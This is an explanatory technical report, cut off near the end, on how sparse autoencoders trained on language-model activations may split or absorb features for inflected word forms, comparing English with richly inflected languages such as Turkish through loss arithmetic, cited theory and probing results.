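# Morphological richness and the splitting of features in learned dictionaries

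## What are inflection, learned dictionaries, feature splitting and feature absorption?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept that a person can recognise, such as French text, court cases or houses. With such a dictionary, they can check which concepts are active while the model produces an answer, and switch some off to see what changes.

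When words change form, it is not obvious what should count as one concept. English has *house* and *houses*. The Turkish noun for house has around a hundred forms, which mark number, case and possessor. A learned dictionary could have one feature for house and a few more for plural, possessor and so on, which every noun in the language would share. It could also have a separate feature for each form, and then Turkish would need dozens of entries for what English covers with one or two. Asking which of these happens requires some terms from linguistics and some from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

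### Words and their forms

Linguists call the word as a unit of meaning a lexeme, and each of the shapes it takes an inflected form. The lexeme RUN, in the example of Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *Morphologically Aware Word-Level Translation*, has the forms *run*, *runs*, *ran* and *running*. The form that a printed dictionary lists, here *run*, is the lemma. The forms mark grammatical values such as plural, past or dative. (Linguists usually say "features", a word that interpretability uses for dictionary entries.)

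A lexeme's paradigm is the set of all its forms. In *On the Complexity and Typology of Inflectional Morphological Systems*, Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues define a paradigm as a map from slots to forms, where a slot is a bundle of grammatical values. In the paradigm of the Spanish verb *poner*, "to put", the slot for present subjunctive, second person singular holds *pongas*. Linguists call it syncretism when several slots hold the same form, as in *I walk* and *you walk*.

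Inflection produces forms of the same lexeme, while derivation makes a new one, as when *teach* yields *teacher*. The boundary between them is debatable. For example, a Turkish suffix turns *öl-*, "die", into *öldür-*, "kill". The dataset that Cotterell and colleagues used lists such causatives as separate lexemes, which makes its Turkish paradigms smaller than if they were treated as inflected forms. The same choice affects how we count features. A feature that fires only on *öldür-* is specific to one form of "die" if the causative is inflection, but is an ordinary feature for the word "kill" if it is derivation.

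Languages also differ in how they build their forms. In a strictly isolating language, each morpheme, the smallest meaningful piece of language, is a separate word (*SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0*, 2020, a competition in generating inflected forms). *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) lists Chinese and Vietnamese as having almost no productive morphology. In Mandarin, for example, *fángzi* ("house") has the same form in *yī dòng fángzi* ("one house") and *sān dòng fángzi* ("three houses").

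A fusional language packs several grammatical values into one ending. Russian *domam*, "to the houses", is *dom* (house) plus *-am*, which marks plural and dative together and has no separate part for either. An agglutinative language gives each value its own piece. Turkish *evlerden*, "from the houses", is *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural) and *-den* (from). *VerChol* (2026), a proposal for splitting up words in agglutinative languages, puts the number of people who speak such languages, including Tamil, Korean and Swahili, at over a billion.

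Arabic forms words by combining a root with a pattern. The consonants *b-y-t* carry the meaning of "house", and the vowels between them change from *bayt* ("house") to *buyūt* ("houses"). Vania and Lopez (2017), in *From Characters to Words to in Between*, note that the Arabic text in their experiments omits the vowel marks, so *maktab* appears as *mktb*. A model trained on such text gets less of the pattern than a listener does.

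These types are tendencies, and *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) describes them as gradient, with most languages mixing several. In English, for example, the verb ending *-s* fuses person, number and tense, but the noun *houses* divides into *house* and *-s* about as neatly as any Turkish word does.

### Two measures of richness

The simplest measure of morphological richness is the size of the paradigm. In the published version of their paper, Cotterell and colleagues count distinct forms, so *walk* scores 4 (*walk, walks, walked, walking*) and *be*, the most varied English verb, scores 8. Nearly all English verbs have 4 or 5 forms, while a verb in Archi, a language of Dagestan, has thousands.

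Size leaves out how hard the forms are to guess from one another. The same study measures this with conditional entropy, the number of bits still needed to specify something once something else is known. In the simplest case, where all lexemes have the same number *n* of distinct forms, arranged in the same way, the measure is

$$\text{irregularity} = \frac{H(\text{paradigm} \mid \text{lemma})}{n-1}$$

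The numerator is the information needed to write out the rest of the paradigm given the lemma (here, the form that is easiest to predict from scratch), and the division averages it over the other forms. The measure allows a form to be predicted from forms other than the lemma. For example, German *Händen*, "to the hands", is hard to predict from *Hand*, but easier to predict from the plural *Hände*, because one only has to add *-n*.

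A preprint of the study by Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues (2018) gives figures for each language. It merges slots whose forms are identical for every lexeme before counting them, so its paradigm sizes do not match the published counts. Its noun and verb headings also appear to be swapped, since English is listed with five noun slots and two verb slots, so this report reverses them. A higher irregularity score means that forms are less predictable.

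| Language | Verb slots | Verb irregularity | Noun slots | Noun irregularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.10 |
| German | 29 | 0.32 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 25 | 0.27 | 12 | 1.67 |
| Finnish | – | – | 28 | 0.11 |
| Hungarian | 59 | 0.04 | 34 | 0.38 |
| Arabic | 112 | 0.44 | 36 | 0.21 |
| Turkish | 120 | 0.65 | 108 | 0.26 |

Turkish nouns have nine times as many slots as Russian nouns and are far more regular. The published study found a trade-off of this kind across 36 languages (p < 0.037), and no language in the sample had paradigms that were both large and highly irregular. A learned dictionary could therefore, in principle, describe the largest paradigms with a small set of reusable features, one per grammatical value. But the scores measure regularity in spelling, and do not show that a language model's internal activity is equally regular.

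Morphological richness also makes individual forms rare. In samples of about 1.2 million words each, Vania and Lopez counted 81,100 distinct words in English and 188,400 in Finnish, though the texts came from different sources and Finnish also writes its compounds as single words. Czarnowska and colleagues remark that many native speakers of Spanish may never have encountered *tosed*, the plural command "cough!". They report that one system for translating single words from French to Spanish got 50.6% of infinitives right but 1.5% of plural commands like this one. The system matched whole words by their vectors, without any representation of lexemes. Any method that has to learn each form separately will face the same shortage of examples.

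### From neurons to dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The obvious approach of interpreting these numbers one neuron at a time worked poorly for years. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to such unrelated inputs polysemantic.

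The leading explanation was superposition. A model may have more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons, and lets the directions overlap a little. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that this works only if few concepts are active at once, because otherwise the overlaps interfere. If models work this way, researchers should look for these directions, and SAEs are a way to find them.

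Several papers challenged this reasoning in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons of a model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) give as sparse a description as SAE features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

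In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and replied that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Single neurons may therefore be readable even though a full account of one token is still very long. The dispute is mostly about whether SAEs are needed at all. The question about inflection remains either way, because a neuron could be specific to one form of a word just as a dictionary entry could.

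An SAE has two parts. In the notation of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of feature strengths, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of *x*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The function σ sets negative values to zero, so each feature is either off or on with some positive strength. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength, plus the constant *b*<sub>dec</sub>. The encoder determines when a feature fires and the decoder determines what it contributes, and the two need not agree, which will matter for absorption.

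Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss. Cunningham and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths as a penalty, and α sets the size of that penalty. This keeps the number of active features low. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest few activations.

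A dictionary's width is the number of features it contains. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 features wide on a layer with 512 neurons. A dictionary's L0 is the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. L0 is usually far smaller than the width. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines one dictionary with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59.

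### Splitting, absorption and composition

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in October 2023. They trained dictionaries of increasing width on the same model and compared their features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature. The one with 4,096 had three, of which one responded more to letters, another more to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. The one with 16,384 had many more. Features could merge as well as split from one width to the next, so they didn't form a simple tree.

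If the model represents the lexeme *house* by a direction **h** and plural by a direction **p**, its activation is **h** on *house* and **h** + **p** on *houses*. A dictionary that matched this structure would have a house feature that fires on both words and a plural feature that fires on all plurals, so two features would be active on *houses*. The code would be sparser if one feature fired in place of both, and this can happen in several ways.

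In splitting, the general feature disappears. One narrow feature fires on *house* and another, with direction **h** + **p**, fires on *houses*, but no feature fires on both. The lexeme is represented only by what the two directions share. Bussmann and colleagues describe the same outcome for punctuation, where features for commas, periods and question marks each contain the direction for "punctuation mark" and no feature represents punctuation in general.

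In absorption, the general house feature still fires on most of what it should, but not on *houses*, because a narrower feature fires there and supplies both **h** and **p**. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, found a feature for words beginning with S that did not fire on "short", where the feature for "short" supplied the "begins with S" direction instead. They trace absorption to hierarchy, in which a child feature occurs only when its parent does. *Houses* is a child of both "house" and "plural", so either parent's feature can fail to fire on it. Turkish *evlerden* has three parents, "house", "plural" and "from".

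Splitting and absorption are hard to tell apart in English because most nouns have only two forms. A feature that fires on *house* and not on *houses* could be called either a feature for the singular or a house feature with a gap. The difference is clear in longer paradigms. A Turkish feature that fires on every form of *ev* except *evler* has a gap, whereas a dictionary with separate features for *ev*, *evler* and *evde* ("in the house") has no single feature for the lexeme.

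Composition merges independent concepts into one feature. The standard example is a feature for "red triangle" in a dictionary that ought to have separate features for "red" and "triangle". A feature for "house and plural" is the same kind of merger, since houses can be singular and plurals need not be houses. Its direction is **h** + **p**, the same as that of the narrow features in the other two cases, so distinguishing the three cases requires checking what happened to the general features for "house" and "plural".

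Opinions differ on how much harm splitting does. Chanin and colleagues found one dictionary with separate features for tokens beginning with capital L and lowercase l, and did not think this was necessarily a problem, since both were easy to find. Bussmann and colleagues object that the model may use the general concept, which the dictionary no longer represents. Chanin and colleagues seem right about a pair of features, but their view is harder to defend for a Turkish noun. Someone who wanted to switch off "house" might have to find a hundred features, some of them for forms that rarely occur.

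The experiments use probes and ablation. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as plural, directly from the activations. They judge features by comparison with probes. Chanin and colleagues also use probes to detect splitting. If a probe that can use two features does much better than a probe that can use only one, the concept is probably divided between them. Ablation means setting a feature to zero and measuring the change in the model's output. This tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the feature, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present.

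### Three meanings of "fragmentation"

The claim that a richly inflected language fragments a model's concepts may mean any of three things, which later sections cover in turn.

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, may split a word into several tokens. The usual method, byte pair encoding, builds tokens by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of characters. *VerChol* stresses that this method takes no account of roots or suffixes. In an example from Vania and Lopez, it divides *wants* into *w* and *ants*. No single token then stands for the word, and there is no obvious place to look for its meaning.

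The model may also represent *house* and *houses* separately, with no shared direction. A dictionary with a separate feature for each form would then describe the model accurately. Bricken and colleagues lean towards a similar view of splitting in general, conjecturing that models contain many narrow features close together, which a small dictionary merges into one and a large dictionary separates.

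Alternatively, the model may store the forms together and the dictionary may split them. In that case, the separate features are a by-product of training for sparsity, and a different training method might recover the shared feature. Bussmann and colleagues explain much feature splitting this way. They cite earlier work in which, after a dictionary was doubled in size, only a third of its features were new concepts. The rest represented information the smaller dictionary already captured, but more sparsely.

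A probe can help to separate the last two. Researchers can train it to recognise "house" on some forms of the word and test it on forms left out of training. If it succeeds, the forms share something in the activations, and a dictionary with no common feature has failed to capture it. A difference in what two features predict is weaker evidence, because a feature for *houses* will make *are* more likely than *is* as the next word, but so would a shared plural direction.

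The causes can also combine, as they did in the first case. Bricken and colleagues traced the base64 feature for digits to the tokeniser. Two digits in a row would have formed a single token, so a token with only one digit suggests that the next character is not a digit. The model had learned this pattern, and the wider dictionary had a separate feature for it.

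## Why would a sparse dictionary give a word form its own feature?

Training an SAE tends to produce a feature for *houses* if that feature lowers the loss, because nothing in the loss refers to concepts. Some arithmetic shows how much the feature could lower the loss, and why that amount differs between English and Turkish.

### The saving and the price

Suppose that a model represents each lexeme and each grammatical value as a direction of length 1, that all these directions are at right angles to one another, and that the activation on a word is the sum of the directions for its lexeme and grammatical values. Every form of an English noun is then a sum of two directions, one for the lexeme and one for singular or plural. The next section discusses whether real models do anything like this.

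The activation on *houses* is then **h** + **p**, and separate features for "house" and "plural" rebuild it by firing at strength 1 each. The L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths, comes to 2. (The constant α multiplies all such figures equally and does not affect the comparison.)

A form-specific feature can rebuild the same activation alone. Its direction must also have length 1. Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that without this rule, training could lower the penalty simply by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. By Pythagoras' theorem, **h** + **p** has length √2, so the form-specific feature must fire at strength √2. The penalty drops from 2 to about 1.41, and the reconstruction is just as good.

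If a model represents Turkish *evlerimde* ("in my houses") as the sum of four orthogonal unit directions, for house, plural, my and in, the L1 penalty is 4 with separate features and √4 = 2 with one feature for the whole form. In general, a single feature reduces the penalty for a form made of *k* such directions from *k* to √*k*, and the number of active features from *k* to 1. Both reductions are larger in languages that mark more grammatical values within a word.

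Form-specific features also take up more of the dictionary as the number of forms grows. The loss does not penalize width, but researchers fix the width before training, so a feature that fires only on *evlerimde* leaves one fewer for other concepts. For 1,000 English nouns with two forms each, a dictionary needs 2,000 form-specific features, or 1,002 separate ones (one per noun, plus singular and plural). A Turkish noun has 2 numbers, 7 possessor settings (six persons and none) and 6 cases, which makes 84 combinations, so 1,000 nouns need 84,000 form-specific features or 1,015 separate ones. The figure of 84 is a simplification, lower than the 108 noun slots in the data of Cotterell and colleagues. It also counts combinations of values, not spellings, and one spelling can cover several combinations. *Evleri* can mean "her houses", "their house" or "their houses".

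As a compromise, a dictionary could also represent Turkish with one feature per noun and one for each combination of endings, so that "plural, my, in" would be a single feature shared by all nouns.

| Language and dictionary | Features for 1,000 nouns | L1 penalty per word | Active features per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, separate | 1,002 | 2 | 2 |
| English, one per form | 2,000 | 1.41 | 1 |
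| Turkish, separate | 1,015 | 4 | 4 |
| Turkish, one per noun and one per combination of endings | 1,084 | 2.73 | 2 |
| Turkish, one per form | 84,000 | 2 | 1 |

The compromise needs 69 more features than the separate dictionary and achieves nearly two thirds of the possible saving. Achieving the rest would take another 83,000 features. So if sparsity pushes Turkish features to merge, features for bundles of endings should appear well before features for whole word forms, and a researcher who looked only for form-specific features would miss them. English nouns mark only number, so they have no such intermediate step.

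This calculation is only illustrative, and its results are sensitive to its assumptions. If the directions for "house" and "plural" overlapped with a cosine of 0.5, the form-specific feature would have to fire at √3, or 1.73, and more than half of the English saving would disappear. The calculation also treats all forms alike, but a feature produces a saving only when its form occurs, and many Turkish forms are rare.

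A TopK SAE, one of the newer designs without an L1 penalty, keeps a fixed number *K* of features active on each token. The difference between 2 and √2 then no longer matters, only the number of active features. A form-specific feature for *evlerimde* frees three places, which other features can use to describe the topic or the sentence around the word. Merging reduces the reconstruction error if *K* is too small to cover everything there is to describe, but gains nothing if *K* is larger than that. A value of *K* that is generous for English could therefore be tight for Turkish.

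Bussmann and colleagues use a variant called BatchTopK, which pools the budget of active features over a batch of tokens and keeps the largest activations in the whole batch. A heavily inflected word can then use more features than the average token. But one feature at strength 2 is more likely to be kept than four at strength 1, so pooling does not remove the incentive to give a word form its own feature.

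### When one concept implies another

Chanin and colleagues used synthetic data to test the effect of sparsity. They built the data from four known true features with mutually orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 occurred in 25% of the inputs and each of the other three in 5%. Each input was the sum of the features that occurred in it, all at strength 1. They then trained an SAE with four features and an L1 penalty on 100 million such inputs. When the true features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four.

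Next they let feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, still in 5% of inputs, and changed nothing else. The SAE learned features 2 and 3 as before. Its feature for 0 kept the correct decoder direction, but the encoder gained a negative component along feature 1. As a result, it did not fire when feature 1 was present, and so missed a fifth of the inputs containing feature 0. The SAE's feature for 1 fired at the right times, but its decoder direction became the sum of the directions for features 0 and 1.

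They also prove that this arrangement lowers the loss. Call the direction of the general concept **g** and that of the specific one **s**, and let a number δ between 0 and 1 set the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | **g** − δ**s** | **g** |
| Specific feature | **s** | **s** + δ**g** |

On an input **g** + **s**, the general feature fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1. The reconstruction is

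$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{g} + (\mathbf{s} + \delta\,\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$$

which is perfect whatever δ is. On **g** alone, only the general feature fires, and again the reconstruction is perfect. The average penalty is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general only}}$$

where the two *p*s are the shares of inputs that contain both concepts and only the general one. This falls steadily as δ grows, and since the reconstruction error stays at zero, nothing pulls the other way. The lowest value is at δ = 1, where absorption is complete.

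In this proof the penalty on **g** + **s** falls from 2 to 1, rather than to √2 as in the calculation for *houses*, because the absorbing direction **s** + δ**g** grows longer than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the penalty becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which decreases monotonically from 2 to √2, so the conclusion still holds. The proof establishes that absorption lowers the penalty, but it compares only dictionaries in this family. The experiment shows that training does lead to absorption.

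Real concepts rarely meet the conditions "always at strength 1" and "only together", so Chanin and colleagues relaxed both. When the general concept's strength varied, its feature no longer turned off completely. It fired at 0.22 when both concepts were present at strength 1, and turned off only when the general concept was weaker (at 0.75, for example). When the specific concept occurred alone 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 when both concepts were present and at 1 when only the general one was. They call this partial absorption.

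Absorption also appeared with BatchTopK, in an experiment with twelve true features and a budget of two active features per input. Under the stated probabilities, inputs contain 2.14 true features on average, slightly over the limit. Absorbing the general feature whenever the specific one is present lowers the average to 1.90, which is within the limit.

### Word forms have several parents

The concept "short" is nested inside "starts with S", because every instance of "short" starts with S. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines hierarchical concepts by this kind of set inclusion. "House" and "plural" overlap in *houses*, but neither contains the other, since each also occurs without the other.

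The difference matters for the price. In the toy model the specific concept has a direction of its own, **s**, which the dictionary needs a feature for in any case. Absorbing **g** into that feature costs no additional entry, and the SAE had four features before and after. *Houses*, on the assumptions above, has no direction beyond **h** + **p**. A feature for it is an extra entry that adds nothing to what the dictionary can represent, and only makes the code sparser. (An exception would be a form with a meaning of its own, such as *glasses* for spectacles, where the model may well have a further direction to represent.)

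This kind of merging is called feature composition. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the simplest example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Three colours and three shapes need either six separate features, with two active at a time, or nine combined features, with one active. *Tree SAE* (2026) likewise notes that a composed feature can match the reconstruction at a lower L0. Combining colours and shapes adds only three dictionary entries, but combining 1,000 nouns with 84 sets of values would take 84,000 entries, so the example makes composition look more likely for inflection than it is.

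Trained dictionaries can merge several features into one. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths on GPT-2 Small and found features in the larger ones that resembled combinations of features from a smaller one. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". None of their examples concerns inflection, but a feature for an inflected word form would involve the same type of merging.

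A feature for *houses* is nested inside the more general features for "house" and "plural". Dorrell's main result is that, at an optimum of the L1 objective, no feature is active only when another is active. A feature for *houses* therefore can't coexist with a "house" feature that fires on every form of the word. Either the dictionary has no feature for *houses*, or the "house" feature doesn't fire on the plural. The same holds for the "plural" feature. If the Turkish word *evlerimde* ("in my houses") had its own feature, the four general features for "house", "plural", "my" and "in" could not fire on it.

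The holes would probably be uneven. A lexeme feature can lose at most its own 84 forms, but "plural" can lose forms of every noun in the language. If common words get their own features first, "plural" could end up firing mainly on the plurals of uncommon nouns. Someone who tested it on everyday vocabulary might then conclude that the model had no general representation of plural.

In Dorrell's analysis, whether a word form gets its own feature depends on the dictionary's width. Separate features for "house" and "plural" satisfy the condition for an optimum, because each still ranges from absent to fully present while the other is off. In the toy experiment with independent features, 0 and 1 occurred together by chance in about 1% of inputs, and the SAE kept them separate because it had no spare entry for the combination. But Dorrell shows that as a dictionary widens, the optimum divides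 the data further, until every ray (all activations that point the same way, whatever their strength) has its own feature. Under the assumptions above, every word form is a ray, so each would get its own feature. The argument strictly holds only at widths that Dorrell calls unrealistic. They grow with the square of the number of data points, and a million tokens would require about half a trillion features.

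Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that at practical widths the pressure favours separate features. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word when both are present, but describing a tree without a sidewalk takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have needed no more vocabulary. A dictionary with a feature for *houses* and none for "house" has the same difficulty representing *house*.

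They prove that if every combination of *K* features occurs, with freely varying strengths, no dictionary can rebuild all activations with fewer than *K* active features, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. Grammar doesn't meet this condition, because no noun is singular and plural at once. They also prove that dictionaries too small to hold every concept recover the most common ones. This theorem has a milder condition on the data, that for any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other, which is true of "house" and "plural". It also requires a sparsity setting suited to the number of concepts actually present.

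Their tests used SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all the larger ones. In three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest widths, and some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew but returned when it grew further. This is good evidence against the idea that widening a dictionary only fragments it. It is weaker evidence about inflection, because a vector for a whole text is unlikely to record the case of one noun.

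These results conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues set the sparsity to suit the data, whereas merging helps most when too few features can be active. Inflection raises the number of values present on each word, so an L0 chosen for English could fail to meet the theorem's conditions for Turkish, even in the same model and at the same dictionary width.

Bussmann and colleagues change the incentive itself by training nested dictionaries. The first few features must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group must do so, and so on. The small inner dictionary has no room for a separate *houses* feature, so its "house" and "plural" features have to cover that case. On synthetic data where a standard SAE showed absorption, this method kept the general features active. But the synthetic concepts formed a tree in which each child had one parent, so the experiment does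 not show what would happen to a word form with four parents.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts in language models seem to need more than the one direction assumed so far. In Mistral-7B, for instance, the months lie on a ring in calendar order. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) selected 77 features of an existing SAE that respond to month names. The 12 largest contributors supplied only 28% of the activation in that set.

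They prove that such splitting is sometimes unavoidable. Let a concept occupy a subspace of *d* dimensions, let its activations have length *t*, and let at most *k* features fire for it. If *k* is smaller than *d*, the number of directions *N* needed to rebuild every activation with an error of at most ε satisfies

$$N \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where *C* does not depend on ε. With four dimensions and one active feature the exponent is 3, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by eight. With two active features it only doubles. Once *k* reaches *d*, four directions are enough and the error is zero. The simplest case is a plane and a single active feature. One line cannot fill a plane, and a dictionary can only approximate it with a finer and finer fan of lines.

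The theorem assumes that the activations fill a continuous patch of the subspace, which may not be true of inflection. If the six cases of a Turkish noun are six fixed points, six directions represent them exactly and the bound never starts to grow. The bound would apply if strengths varied, so that "plural" was strong on *houses* in one sentence and weak in another. The activations would then spread out between **h** and **p**, and a single form-specific feature would fit only those with one ratio of the two. A dictionary limited to one active feature would need several features for *houses*, but if two could be active, the separate features for **h** and **p** would cover every ratio, and the variation would favor keeping them.

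Dalili and Mahdavi saw this dependence on the budget in synthetic data. For 16-dimensional concepts, lowering L0 from 64 to 32 raised the number of features that carried most of a concept from about 32 to 647 and made reconstruction worse. For 4-dimensional concepts, the number stayed near 8. Inflection alone would add only a few dimensions to a word, so the 4-dimensional result is probably the closer comparison.

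A separate theorem shows that the L1 penalty favours additional directions even when *d* directions already suffice. With a penalty of weight λ, the optimal strength of every active feature is too low by λ, which leaves an error of that size along each direction. A feature that points diagonally between all *d* directions overlaps with this error by λ√*d*, which exceeds the penalty of λ for activating it, so adding the feature lowers the loss. The same advantage of the diagonal gave *houses* a penalty of √2. The proof assumes that activations spread evenly in all directions of the subspace and that the penalty is small enough. Dalili and Mahdavi do not extend it to TopK.

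### Splitting without any inflection

A concept with only two values can also split into more than two features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Three attributes describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. In one part of the model, SAEs trained on these sentences regularly split the last attribute, which has only two values, into ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small group of sentences with the same order of names, and the groups had little overlap and no recognisable meaning.

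Randomness in training did not fully explain this, since SAEs with different random starting points or different training data produced features more alike than chance would predict. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 features pointing at randomly drawn places in the clouds had a lower loss than the obvious dictionary of one feature per cloud, at every strength of the L1 penalty they tried. Presumably the narrow features also capture some of the scatter within a cloud, which a feature aimed at its centre misses.

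In a parallel to the Turkish count, the same study's 216 names and two orders give about 93,000 possible combinations. When the researchers built a dictionary by hand from labelled sentences, about 500 separate features for names and order were enough, and they could change a name or the order by swapping one feature for another. The SAEs in their main experiments had 1,024 features, which was enough for separate features but far too few for one per combination, and training produced neither arrangement. Instead, the SAE features mostly resembled a third arrangement, in which each feature covers a small set of names and the sets overlap.

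This result comes from a small model, a single task and an early type of SAE, so it is mainly a warning about how to read later results. Singular and plural are two values of one attribute, and they could be split in this way in English as easily as in Turkish. Ten plural features in a Turkish dictionary would therefore show that large paradigms cause splitting only if each matched particular word forms and an English dictionary of the same width and L0 had fewer.

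## Do language models store a word's meaning apart from its inflection?

The calculation in the last section assumed that a model represents *houses* as **h** + **p**, a direction for the lexeme plus a direction for plural. If real models do something else, a dictionary with a separate feature for every form may describe them correctly. The assumption requires that the activations for a lexeme's forms have something in common, and that the difference between two forms, such as singular and plural, is the same for every word. A model could meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

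### What probes can read

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested 25 models, from BERT Base with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They tested six models on each language other than English: a small one trained on that language alone, four versions of Qwen2.5 and the multilingual mT5. At every layer, they took the activations on the last token of each word and trained one probe to predict the word's lexeme and another to predict its inflection, such as plural or past tense.

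They used two types of probe, a linear probe and a small neural network. The linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations per label and picks the label with the highest sum. The neural network can also use patterns that no weighted sum captures. The linear probe is the better guide to what an SAE could find, since both work with directions in the activations.

Inflection was easy to decode, with accuracy above 0.9 in most layers for five languages and about 0.8 to 0.9 for Turkish. Lexemes became harder to decode in later layers. In English, a linear classifier's accuracy on lexemes fell from 0.86 in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.75 in the last, and from 0.91 to 0.31 in DeBERTa V3 Large.

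Li and Subramani report the largest drop for Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25, and attribute it to the linear probes. But their figures for individual models show a drop that steep only with the neural-network probes, whose accuracy in the last layer ranged from 0.23 to 0.44. The linear probes still identified Turkish lexemes in that layer with an accuracy of 0.61 to 0.80, and with these probes all five multilingual models ended higher in Turkish than in German or Russian. A shortage of training examples may explain the steep decline, since the Turkish data has only 20,881 words, compared with 193,320 for Russian.

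High accuracy does not show that the forms of a lexeme share anything, because a probe can memorise the lexeme of each form separately. To check for this, Li and Subramani gave every distinct word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. They define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A probe that recognises the word form *houses* can learn that it belongs to the lexeme HOUSE, but it can learn a random label for it just as easily. The real labels are easier to learn only if the model represents *house* and *houses* similarly. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection, while Li and Subramani describe it as close to zero for lexemes.

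A quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, the linear probe identified 97.4% of Turkish lexemes correctly, and 97.6% of random labels. The probe could predict a random label only if that form was in its training data, so nearly all the test words must have been forms it was trained on. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether the probe would recognise a lexeme in a new form.

Results for the middle layer of the same model show how much selectivity depends on the data:

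| Language | Lexemes in the data | Forms per lexeme | Inflection accuracy | Lexeme accuracy | Lexeme selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 11,184 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| German | 24,140 | 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| English | 7,848 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| French | 13,804 | 1.8 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Russian | 20,943 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Turkish | 3,776 | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

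Almost every Chinese lexeme has a single form, so the task is the same with real or random labels and selectivity must be near zero. Selectivity rises with the number of forms from German to Russian. The Russian figure is the study's best evidence for a shared lexeme in a richly inflected language, although the forms could be similar in spelling as well as meaning.

Turkish is an exception. The small dataset is a likelier explanation than a failure by Qwen2.5-7B to connect the forms of a Turkish lexeme. The linear probe got 87.5% of the random Turkish labels right at this depth, so its accuracy on the real labels could not be much higher. The neural-network probe memorised less and had a selectivity of 0.13. In the model trained only on Turkish, the linear probe reached a selectivity of 0.14 in the last layer. A test on forms left out of training would be much more informative than any of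 these numbers.

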